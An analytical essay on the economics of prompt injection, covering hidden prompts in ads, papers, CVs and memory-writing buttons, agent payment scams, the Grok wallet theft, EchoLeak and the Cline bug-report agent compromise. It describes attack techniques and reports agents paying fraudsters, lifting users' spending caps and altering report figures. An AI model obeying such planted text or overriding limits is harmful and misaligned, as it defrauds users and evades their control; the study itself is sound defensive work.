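Someone who plants an instruction on a public web page usually has to wait for an agent to find it. People who submit their text directly know roughly which system will read it. An advertiser sends a page to a network that checks it automatically, a researcher sends a paper to a conference, and a job applicant uploads a CV. Each wants a single favorable decision, most of them for ordinary reasons.

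Hiding an instruction in a CV takes little effort. Unlike a thief, the applicant doesn't have to search for victims, because the employer's software reads every CV it receives. The software already recommends candidates, and a recommendation is all the applicant needs from it. A thief may also need a money mule to move stolen funds, and a bank may reverse the transfer, but an applicant seeking an interview faces neither problem. The attack can still fail if a person reads the CV instead, or if the model ignores the instruction.

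Suppose an applicant spends ten minutes adding a hidden instruction to a CV and sends it to 100 employers. If half of them screen CVs with a language model, and 2% of those models follow it, the applicant gets one extra recommendation on average. That may be worth a great deal to the applicant, though it would be useless to a criminal.

### Twenty-four attempts at one approval

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling glasses that supposedly used military technology. The page had a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 injection attempts aimed at an automated advertisement checker to make it approve the page.

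The attempts differed mainly in how the scammer hid or encoded the text. Some of it was too small or too transparent for a person to see. Some used encodings or foreign languages that a simple filter might miss. A script added more text after the page loaded, when an initial scan might already have finished. Labels in the code numbered the methods.

The scammer probably didn't know whether the checker would read the page as plain text, as HTML code or as an image, and using many variants covers more of these possibilities. If each variant had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the 24 worked would be:

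1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

Once the scammer has written the variants, pasting them into the next page costs nothing.

The true benefit is smaller, because the variants are not independent. A model that refuses an instruction to approve an advertisement will probably refuse the same instruction in another encoding. Each variant also gives the network another chance to detect the attack. If each had an independent 2% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would also be 38%. Using many variants at once therefore suits an attacker who loses little by being caught, such as a scammer who can submit the next advertisement under another name. Most attackers don't use many variants. Of the pages on which Unit 42 detected injections, 75.8% contained only one.

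Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working advertisement checker, and it is unclear whether any checker read this page. Even one approval could be valuable, because a network can show an approved advertisement to thousands of people. Malicious advertisers already pay for services that show reviewers a harmless page. A hidden prompt could serve the same purpose for free, but it leaves the evidence on the page.

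### Research papers that ask for praise

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported hidden prompts in 17 research papers from 14 universities in eight countries (Price, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity*). Their authors hid the prompts in white or microscopic type, in case a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot. Nature then found 18 such papers, all related to computer science, from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine.

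Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18, all on the preprint site arXiv, and sorted them by what they asked for:

| Request to the AI reviewer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Write a positive review | 10 |
| Recommend acceptance | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| Follow an outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention | 3 |

Many of the prompts were almost identical, which Lin takes as a sign that researchers copied them from one another. Nature traced some of the wording to a November 2024 post on X by an Nvidia researcher, according to Techdirt's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review*. The economics of spam predicts this kind of reuse, although here the shared infrastructure was a single social media post.

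Almost certainly, more than 18 papers contained hidden prompts. arXiv keeps old versions of papers and lets anyone download the source files of many of them, so the searches found prompts that authors forgot to remove before posting. They would have missed a prompt that appeared only in the copy sent to a conference.

One of these authors explained the motive to the computer scientist Nil Mamano in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025). The author believed a reviewer had used a language model to reject an earlier paper, and the editors had not assigned another reviewer. The author compared the hidden prompt to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a colleague who steals it. A conference found the prompt, which the co-authors had not known about, and rejected the new paper for misconduct.

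Lin rejects this defence, because a trap doesn't need to help the person who sets it. An instruction to review a different paper would expose the reviewer just as well. Mamano's interviewee replied that a careless reviewer would notice something so odd and work around it. But the trap can be inconspicuous, such as an instruction to include a particular harmless phrase, and conference organisers have since set traps like this on a large scale.

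The prompts can work under favourable conditions. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, the prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

### Conferences plant prompts of their own

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid an instruction in every paper submitted for its 2026 meeting, telling any language model that read the file to include two specific phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

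The phrases exposed 795 reviews written with language models, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use them. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions. That implies roughly 25,000 submissions, so ICML's organisers planted over a thousand times as many prompts as anyone had found planted by authors in 2025.

In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the organisers' instruction more than 80% of the time, far above the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for injections from the web. The instruction was harmless and suited the task of writing a review, whereas most of the web injections told the model to abandon its task. Someone who knows the model's task can exploit this by planting an instruction that fits it.

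The 1% figure also allows a rough estimate of what an author could gain from a hidden prompt. If 1% of reviews come from a model that obeys the prompt, a paper with four reviewers has about a 4% chance of at least one tampered review. If such a review raises the chance of acceptance by 30 percentage points, the prompt adds only about 1.2 points on average. For an author whose one paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, the prompt is not worthwhile if the risk of being caught exceeds about 5%. If being caught would lose the author three such papers, that threshold falls below 2%. The true share of machine-written reviews could be much higher than 1%, because ICML's trap caught only careless copying by reviewers who had promised not to use AI at all.

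Three papers can be at stake because the rules have changed. When ICML learned of hidden prompts in 2025, it found a handful in papers it had already accepted. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls them scientific misconduct and compares them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. Because the meeting was about a week away, the organisers reported the authors to the conference's board but did not reject the papers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now allows the organisers to reject everything an author has submitted, even if some co-authors didn't know about the prompt, and to share offenders' names with other conferences and journals. Another large conference, ICLR, also classes hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

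The organisers' traps can also lead reviewers to blame authors for prompts they didn't write. NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference, used such traps in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer, Sören Auer, who found a hidden prompt in a paper, blamed its authors and initially rejected it. He changed his mind when he saw hidden prompts in a second paper.

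Some conferences now use AI reviewers officially. Since its 2026 meeting, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has given every paper an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human ones. A hidden prompt in a paper submitted there can therefore reach an AI reviewer without a human reviewer breaking the rules by using AI. But the organisers control what the model receives, so they could, for instance, compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page, as Lin recommends.

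Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without giving it instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies in which authors could use repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to raise a paper's score without improving its evidence. Wang and colleagues found much less direct evidence of how authors have adapted since conferences tightened their rules.

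### Hidden text in CVs

Job applicants were hiding keywords in white text, aimed at the software that employers use to sort applications, long before chatbots read their CVs. Fortune (2024) quotes an executive at the staffing company ManpowerGroup who thought this might explain 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted CV and a rejected one. Hiding an instruction to a language model instead takes no more effort. Applicants share the trick on TikTok and Reddit, according to beSpacific's *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It*.

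Estimates of the share of CVs that contain hidden text range from about 1% to 10%. ManpowerGroup finds it in about 100,000 CVs a year, or 10% of those it scans with AI, according to Entrepreneur. The hiring platform Greenhouse found it in 1% of the CVs it processed in the first half of 2025. Greenhouse handles 300 million CVs a year, so that rate would amount to 3 million. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of roughly 200,000 CVs that also found hidden injections in about 1%, more than in the preceding period.

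Even the lower estimate is more than a thousand times the rate on the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 8 pages per million. Only 48 of the prompts they collected promoted job candidates. The comparison is loose because the CV figures include text that gives no instructions. Still, it suggests that people plant text far more often in documents that a machine will use to evaluate them than on web pages that a machine might happen to read.

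Much of this text contains no instructions to the model. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reproduces six cases with personal details removed. They include a long list of skills, a description of experience as a senior data engineer, the employer's own job requirements copied into the CV, and a professional certificate. *ResumeShield* gives a reason why invented qualifications can be more reliable than instructions. Many systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and education and score only those fields, so a false certificate is scored while an instruction to recommend the candidate may not fit into any field.

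It is doubtful that any of this gets people hired. In Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, recruiters say that it doesn't sway their software, though they have an obvious reason to discourage it. In controlled experiments cited by *ResumeShield*, hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated, but the advantage collapsed once many did. Employers have a limited number of interviews to offer, so each new cheat reduces what the others gain, much as competing botnets drove down the price of infected computers.

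Recruiters can find some hidden prompts by changing the colour of the text. A British recruiter turned all the text in an engineer's CV black and found an instruction to ChatGPT at the bottom, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Some recruiters automatically reject anyone they catch, which should deter strong candidates more than those who expect to be rejected anyway.

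### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some companies use website buttons to get AI assistants to recommend them. Microsoft (2026) studied buttons that offer to summarise an article with AI. Each button is a link that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

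Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Some of the prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store.

When the user clicks, the text arrives as the user's own message. Strictly speaking, this differs from indirect prompt injection, in which the assistant comes across the text while reading something else. Tags that separate the user's words from a website's help the company that planted the text, because they mark it as the user's.

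An instruction stored in memory is also worth more than one on an ordinary page, because it can affect every later answer on the subject instead of just one. Suppose that 1,000 people click a button, 50 of their assistants store the instruction, and one of those people later becomes a customer worth $200 in profit. The company has earned $200 with a free tool. Microsoft traced the buttons to publicly available tools, including a software package called CiteMET and website plug-ins. Some were marketed as a "growth hack", and a company can use these tools without knowing anything about prompt injection.

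Microsoft counted prompts and companies but not clicks, stored instructions or sales, so its figures show that real companies do this but not how well it works. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

### Who pays and who is harmed

Microsoft compares these prompts to search-engine spam, in which site owners manipulate rankings to attract visitors, and to adware, which stays on a user's computer and keeps showing advertisements. As with search spam, the company that hopes to gain pays any cost of the manipulation, while honest competitors lose customers and users get worse advice. But an assistant may recommend only one company and sound impartial, whereas a search engine still lists the competitors.

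The harm to each user is usually small and hard to notice. Someone who books a mediocre hotel on an assistant's advice has no missing money to report and may never suspect the hotel's website. Several of the prompts in Microsoft's collection tried to influence medical or financial advice, where the stakes are higher.

Lawful businesses have good reasons to become the largest group planting hidden prompts on the web. They already own websites with readers, can sell to anyone an assistant sends them, and don't have to cash out stolen money. One of Unit 42's examples is a spa in Costa Rica that hid instructions on its own site for writing a glowing review of its services.

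Microsoft reports that every case it found involved a real company and none involved hackers or scammers. This is limited evidence about who uses the method, because Microsoft was looking for promotional prompts, which businesses are the most likely to write. Criminals can use it too. Unit 42 found a site impersonating a well-known betting company, with text in its footer that presented it as the only trustworthy official site. An assistant that repeated this claim would send users to a phishing page. Job applicants probably account for many more hidden prompts than businesses do, if one counts texts instead of websites.

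### Penalties for planters with names

An anonymous scammer who gets caught loses an advertisement and perhaps an account. Researchers and applicants have to put their names on what they submit, so the penalty can follow them. If q is the chance of being caught and L is what the planter then loses, a prompt pays only when:

expected gain > cost of planting + q × L

Planting a hidden prompt costs almost nothing in all these cases, so the decision depends mostly on q × L. For the seller of the glasses, L is roughly the cost of opening another account, so the seller can risk 24 conspicuous attempts. For a researcher, L may be the loss of every paper under review and of their reputation with other conferences. The researcher therefore has more reason to prefer text that could pass for an accident or ordinary self-promotion, which is also harder to find.

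Businesses have more to lose than the scammer, because a regulator, a competitor or a journalist can find a company with an address and customers. So far, though, businesses seem to risk little. Microsoft removed the companies' names from the examples it published, so the 31 companies avoided even public embarrassment. The main response it describes is to filter known prompts and let users inspect and delete what Copilot has remembered. This reduces the gain from planting such a prompt but does not increase L, so a company that fails can try new wording.

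## Pages that tell agents to pay or trade

Some web pages tell AI agents to send money. Three security companies published examples in 2026: Unit 42 in March, Forcepoint in April and Zscaler in July. Together they name 15 sites. None of them reports that a user lost money because an agent obeyed one of these pages.

### Fifteen sites and about five planters

The three lists overlap. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten planted texts that Forcepoint found on ten sites. Only two are requests for money, and Unit 42 had already listed the page containing one of them. Unit 42's examples also include a running-shoe shop that Zscaler later linked to whoever was behind nine other sites.

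| Instruction to the agent | Sites | Apparent planter |
|---|---|---|
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | 2 | Someone whose PayPal link shares its name with one of the sites |
| Make a donation through a payment link | 2 | The site owners |
| Subscribe to a paid "Pro" plan | 1 | The seller of the plan |
| Buy a $3 software key, $45 running shoes or something similar | 10 | Whoever runs a particular GitHub account |

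The page with the $5,000 instruction could well be a joke. Sewani considers the instruction a weapon rather than a test because it specifies the amount, the link and each click, but a prankster can write precise steps just as easily. A request for $5,000 is also more likely than a small one to exceed a spending limit or catch the user's attention, and a careful thief would not name the PayPal account after the website.

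The donation requests and the "Pro" plan look more like pushy selling. Both donation sites put the request in the page's metadata, where human visitors won't see it.

Several of Forcepoint's other eight texts seem playful. One asks for a poem about corn. Another asks for a secret key but tells the AI system not to reveal "the flag", which is what hacking contests call the answer to a puzzle. Sewani suspects that somebody planted a third text to learn which AI systems obey before trying anything worse.

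### One planter with ten shopfronts

The planter that Zscaler investigated did more work. One of the planter's sites imitates the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The planter filled it with search terms so that programmers' agents would find it when looking for the library or help with an error. According to the hidden text, the agent needs a $3 licence key to fix the error, and can pay by card or in cryptocurrency. Anyone who pays in cryptocurrency gets a fake key. Human visitors see the same payment options.

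The planter also has ten code repositories on GitHub, each linking to a site of this kind. The repositories are named as tools for booking restaurants, applying for visas or watching for new sneakers. An agent doing one of those jobs is more likely than most to have permission to pay.

Most of the sums are small, though the $45 shoes are an exception. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, who suspects that the attacker chose payments of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

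Cryptocurrency transactions are public, so Zscaler could check the planter's wallet. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requests, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Card payments are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone paid the site by card.

Whoever hid the text on the shoe page may not be a criminal. The text describes the purchase as a test that the agent will fail unless it buys immediately. That could be true or a trick, since Unit 42 has seen others disguise malicious requests as testing. Charging human developers for a fake key looks more like fraud.

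Zscaler gave an agent payment tools with no spending limit and ran it on 26 models. Four paid for the key: two of Meta's Llama 3 models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models had replaced all four by the end of 2026.

A separate site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contains hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine in some tests, but none did when they could compare it with the real site. Like the text on the fake betting site that Unit 42 found, this injection can work on assistants that can't make payments, since they only have to recommend the site.

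### Two agents that gave away their money

The clearest theft in 2026 took place on the social network X rather than through a planted web page. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a cryptocurrency wallet that it could use through a trading bot called Bankrbot. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an X user first sent the wallet a digital membership card that unlocked the ability to make transfers. The user then asked Grok to translate a message from Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot. The message was an order to transfer three billion tokens to the user's wallet, and Bankrbot carried it out.

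Estimates of the stolen tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. The thief soon sold them, but BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money has been returned and the rest is in dispute. If so, the thief has kept at most $30,000 to $40,000. This was a targeted attack in Herley's sense, on a wallet whose contents anyone could look up. The agent obeyed, no person had to confirm the transfer, and no bank could reverse it.

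*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares this theft with an apparent accident. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and the agent sent everything it had, which its operator valued at about $450,000. Without a spending limit, an agent's extractable value can be its whole balance, even when someone asks for far less.

### What a payment page has to earn

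Suppose that 10,000 agents visit a page with a payment instruction and 1% of them obey it. Of those, 2% can pay without asking their user to confirm. A quarter of the payments escape reversal, and each is for $100. The planter can expect to make:

10,000 × 1% × 2% × 25% × $100 = $50

All these figures are invented. They give the planter half a cent per visit, so if he also rents a tool for $150 a month, he needs 30,000 agent visits a month to break even. Even then his income would be erratic, because he would keep an average of 1.5 payments a month and none in about 22% of months.

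Few pages get that many agent visits. RUSI, a British security think tank, reports in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* that the British department store John Lewis attributes 2.5% of searches to AI agents, up from 0.3% a year earlier. The typical hacked website that Grier and colleagues studied received about 30 lookups a day. If agents made 2.5% of those, the site would get about 23 agent visits a month. A site just inside the top 1% would get about 17,000, which is still too few.

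The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected take per 10,000 visits | Visits needed to cover $150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 30,000 |
| 20% of agents can pay without confirmation | $500 | 3,000 |
| All payments escape reversal | $200 | 7,500 |
| Only 0.1% of agents obey | $5 | 300,000 |
| Each payment is $3 | $1.50 | 1,000,000 |

Doubling any of the factors doubles the take, but some can grow more than others. The share of payments that escape reversal can only quadruple, from 25% to 100%. Compliance could in theory rise a hundredfold, but developers are working to reduce it. The share of agents that can pay without confirmation could rise fiftyfold, and companies that sell shopping agents have good reason to raise it. That share will probably matter most as agents gain payment powers. If it reached 20%, the site just inside the top 1% would be profitable.

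Payments of $3 don't look worthwhile in the table, but lowering the payment can also change the other factors. Suppose that 20% of agents can spend $3 without confirmation and that no user bothers to dispute such a payment. The planter then makes $60 per 10,000 visits, slightly more than he would from $100 payments. Banker's explanation for the low prices therefore makes economic sense.

An attacker who makes half a cent per agent can also spend very little on delivery. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, planted instructions in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the bank's assistant read the description, and an attacker could then use the assistant to phish the customer. Reaching all of Bunq's 20 million customers would cost €400,000, so an attacker who made half a cent from each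 would lose most of that money. The method makes more sense against a few wealthy customers.

### Confirmation, limits and reversal

Banker advises users to require human approval for every payment an agent makes. In the example, 98 of the 100 obedient agents already have to ask. If their users carelessly approve one in 50 of these requests, the planter receives about two more payments, which doubles the planter's income. A busy user might approve a $3 licence fee in the middle of a programming job.

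Requiring the user's confirmation also fails if the agent can supply it itself. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models lifted the user's spending caps when they could read one-time passwords in the user's email, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

Limits work better when a separate program enforces them. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 messages against 14 models. The messages came from a public contest in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into making forbidden transfers. The models paid a recipient that the rules didn't allow in 140 of 76,842 runs when they decided alone, and in none of 69,297 runs when a program checked each transfer against the rules. Uchibeke's company develops such checks, but the result is plausible because the program checks only the payment,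 not whatever persuaded the model to make it.

If an agent can pay only approved recipients, an attacker who plants instructions on a page gets almost nothing unless he is on the list. This suits a business that pays the same suppliers every month, but not someone who wants an agent to find the cheapest shoes on the web. A spending cap suits that shopper better. It reduces what an attacker gains from each successful attack but doesn't prevent the attack, and it gives attackers a reason to ask for small sums.

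The rules on getting money back are less settled. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*, reports that large banks are worried about fraud through these agents. RUSI gives the example of a small British business that lets an agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. UK banks must refund payments the customer did not authorise, but here the bank can argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. A separate scheme refunds customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a transfer, but it doesn't specify what happens when the fraudster tricks only the customer's software.

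If a bank refunds the customer out of its own money instead of reversing the payment, the planter keeps what he took. Refund rules therefore reduce his income only indirectly, by giving banks a stronger reason to block suspicious payments or recover the money. Cryptocurrency lets him avoid reversal altogether, which would quadruple his take in the example.

### Dishonest sellers and false information

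A seller may be able to cheat an agent without planting instructions. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets in a digital currency to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models completed 79 of the 80 tasks, but nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller asked agents to pay again for data it had already sold them, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while the same company's Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A spending cap would do little to stop charges this small, but a program that compared each bill with earlier receipts would have caught the repeat charges.

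*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) also found that false information could work where cruder tricks failed. In a small test, two Claude models operating a cryptocurrency wallet both ignored a fake invoice. But both proposed depositing money in a fake "bridge" (a service that moves cryptocurrency between networks) after reading about it in planted documentation. The agents were trying to do what the user wanted, and the documentation misled them about how to do it.

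Wang and Saxena tested this kind of deception on their share-trading agents. Brokers such as Robinhood now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. The study's main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks. Over about 10,000 decisions, the researchers planted text in what the agent read and counted how often its decision changed.

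False information changed the decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Two false reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, worked on every stock in every trial. An instruction to ignore the user's strategy conflicts with the agent's task, whereas news of an arrest looks like a good reason to sell. A filter that searches for commands would miss such a report. The newer GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of trials with five of the strongest attacks.

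The costs and gains are very uneven:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of one false news item | Less than $0.01 |
| Cost of each additional victim | $0 |
| Orders forced from each agent | About $16,000 |
| Attacker's estimated gain per agent | About $10 |

Each agent had $20,000 to trade with, so a false report could lead it to commit most of its money. Wang and Saxena measured these orders in a simulation but only estimated the $10 gain. The attacker needs capital and a brokerage account to earn it by trading ahead of the agents. The gain is about 0.06% of the $16,000, so even modest trading costs could eliminate it. The gain would also be smaller for shares in large companies, whose prices move less in response to each order.

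Still, at a 62% success rate, a $10 gain would be worth about $6 for each agent that reads the news, more than 1,000 times the half cent in the payment example. One post read by a thousand agents would bring in about $6,000. The attacker doesn't have to write a new post for each victim, but does for each stock, because false news about one company rarely affects trades in another. Nobody has published a figure for how many agents read the same feeds, so it is unclear whether such an attack would be profitable today.

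Asking the user to confirm would help less with trades than with payments, because the false report might convince the user too. Limiting the size of each trade would reduce the attacker's gain. Wang and Saxena also had three AI analysts assess the stock separately and another agent combine their views before the trade. This cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 9%. Letting the analysts debate the news made almost no difference.

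### Is collecting the money what holds planters back?

Payment pages are rare, and few agents can pay. This fits the idea that the difficulty of getting paid limits mass injection, but refusals by models could explain why the pages are rare just as well. In Zscaler's test, 22 of the 26 models didn't pay even though they had payment tools and no spending limit. When so few models obey, someone who plants these pages earns little, even if the models that obey can pay easily.

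Job applicants also hide text that has to get past language models, and it appears in about 1% or more of CVs, so refusals alone don't stop people from planting text. Applicants have no stolen money to cash out, which fits the prediction, but hidden text may also be common in CVs because applicants know that a machine will read it and risk less than thieves do.

Criminals who already have a way to collect money have begun adding injections to it. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000 that the security company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The senders posed as company founders or chief executives and wrote mostly to financial controllers, who could approve such a payment. The emails also contained invisible text for any AI agent that read them. The fraud could work without the injection, so adding one took the criminals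 little extra effort.

The planter with ten shopfronts fits less well, because he built the sites before many agents could pay. But they may have taken little effort to build. SC Media points out that the code has the detailed comments typical of AI-written programs. The sites could also take money from people.

A better test will come as more users let agents spend small sums without asking. If collecting the money is the main obstacle for attackers, pages that tell agents to pay should then multiply much faster than pages with pranks or self-promotion. If they stay rare, a bigger obstacle is probably that agents refuse to pay or that too few agents visit the pages.

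## Injections aimed at chosen organisations and software developers

An attacker who wants one company's data can send instructions to chosen recipients by email, calendar invitation or shared file, and would gain little from planting them on a public web page. A recipient's agent can often read private messages and documents. Outsiders can't search a company's mailboxes for injections the way they search web archives.

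Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists three conditions for this kind of theft: the system has access to private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send data out. An agent that handles a mailbox meets the first two as soon as a stranger writes to it, so the attacker only has to find a way to get the data out.

Shared files can also spread an injection beyond the people the attacker sent it to. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes a researcher's test on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Hidden text in a Word document made Copilot change the figures in a report and copy that text into the finished file, which could then affect the next document. An attacker could send one such file to a company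 and let its employees spread it, but would have little control over where it went.

### EchoLeak: three months of research, then one email

In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. The employee didn't have to open the email. Copilot could retrieve it while answering an ordinary question about work, and then send private information to the attacker.

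*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attacker needed the email address of an employee who sometimes used Copilot, but no password, malware or access to the company's systems. He didn't need to know what data the company held, because his email could tell Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information available to it. Copilot could read the employee's email and every file the employee could open. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

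Microsoft said that Aim had reported the flaw "before our customers were impacted" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a product that companies were using, but the only known attacks were Aim's own tests.

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. If that research cost $100,000, and finding an employee's address and sending the email cost $1, an attack on one company would cost $100,001. An attack on 10,000 companies would cost $110,000, or $11 each. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. The attack is scalable by Herley's test, even though every email has a named recipient.

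An attacker might still have used the flaw sparingly, because each email adds to the risk that somebody notices the attack and reports it. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw for every customer at once, as it did in May 2025. If one email in 1,000 gave the attack away, the attacker could expect to send about 1,000 before the flaw became worthless. The research would then cost about $100 per email, and if one email in 20 led to a theft, each theft would have to bring in about $2,000 to cover this.

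Most employees' files aren't worth much to a thief, so he would do better to email people who handle mergers, source code or large payments. He has plenty of time for each victim, unlike Klara, Herley's targeted attacker, but he can send only a limited number of emails before someone discovers the flaw he is exploiting.

A criminal who steals documents also has to turn them into money. One way is to demand a ransom for not publishing them. Criminals did this with stolen AI models, prompts and source code in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). A spy who only wants to read the documents can skip this step.

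### Cline: one bug report and 4,000 downloads

Cline is an AI coding assistant that developers install in their code editors or run from the command line. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands.

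The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger and reported it on 1 January 2026. According to his account in *Clinejection* (2026), he wrote to Cline several more times without getting a useful answer. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

Someone else had already used the flaw. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes searching a public archive of GitHub activity and finding a bug report from 28 January with instructions for the agent in its title. The person who filed the report had copied the wording from a public copy of Cline's code where Khan had been testing the attack. About five minutes after filing it, they closed the report and changed its title to "user error". The report has since disappeared from GitHub.

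The agent that read the report had no permission to publish software, but it shared temporary storage with the automated process that built Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could tamper with that storage to take over the build and steal the tokens, or digital keys, it used to publish. The tokens for test versions also worked for ordinary releases.

Cline tried to cancel all of these tokens on 9 February but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line version. On 17 February somebody used the npm token, which still worked, to publish an altered release that stayed available for about eight hours.

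Developers and automated systems downloaded the release about 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Probably fewer people were affected, because one developer can account for several downloads. The release also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, but was otherwise identical to the previous version. Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data, and considers the impact low. Likhith is more worried, because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and stays installed after the owner removes Cline.

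Cline confirms the flaw, the exposed token and the altered release, but describes the injection only as something an attacker could have done. Before the release, Khan had seen signs of tampering in the nightly builds and thought the bug-report agent was the most obvious way in. The report that Bargury recovered makes this explanation much stronger. Neither Bargury nor Cline describes a record of the token being stolen, so the theft remains a convincing inference.

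The attacker was probably not an ordinary criminal. Bargury found that a day earlier the same account had attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, who look for security flaws in the hope of a reward. A bug hunter might also choose a harmless program to prove that the attack worked, although installing it on strangers' computers goes well beyond normal research.

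### What a maintainer's access is worth

The attacker had to compromise only one project, Cline, and everyone who downloaded the altered release then became a victim without further work by the attacker. A watering hole attack works in much the same way, except that a software update goes straight to people's computers.

At the $100 to $180 per thousand that criminals once paid for infected computers, 4,000 would have been worth only $400 to $720. But until 9 February, the same flaw also exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extension, which were more valuable than the token for the command-line version. Khan notes that Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installations, and many copies update themselves. At the same prices, 5 million infected computers would be worth $500,000 to $900,000.

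Those prices are for ordinary computers around 2011. A developer's computer often holds passwords and keys for an employer's systems, so it could be worth much more to a thief. But the thief might not have long to use it. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the altered release 14 minutes after it appeared, because Cline normally published through an automated process and this version came from a user account.

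Suppose an attack on one maintainer's agent costs $500 and succeeds one time in five, so that each success costs $2,500 on average. If the maintainer's package has 4,000 downloads, the attacker breaks even when each download brings in about 63 cents, but with 5 million downloads a twentieth of a cent is enough. An attacker can therefore profit from spending days on a single developer whose own bank account would not justify the effort.

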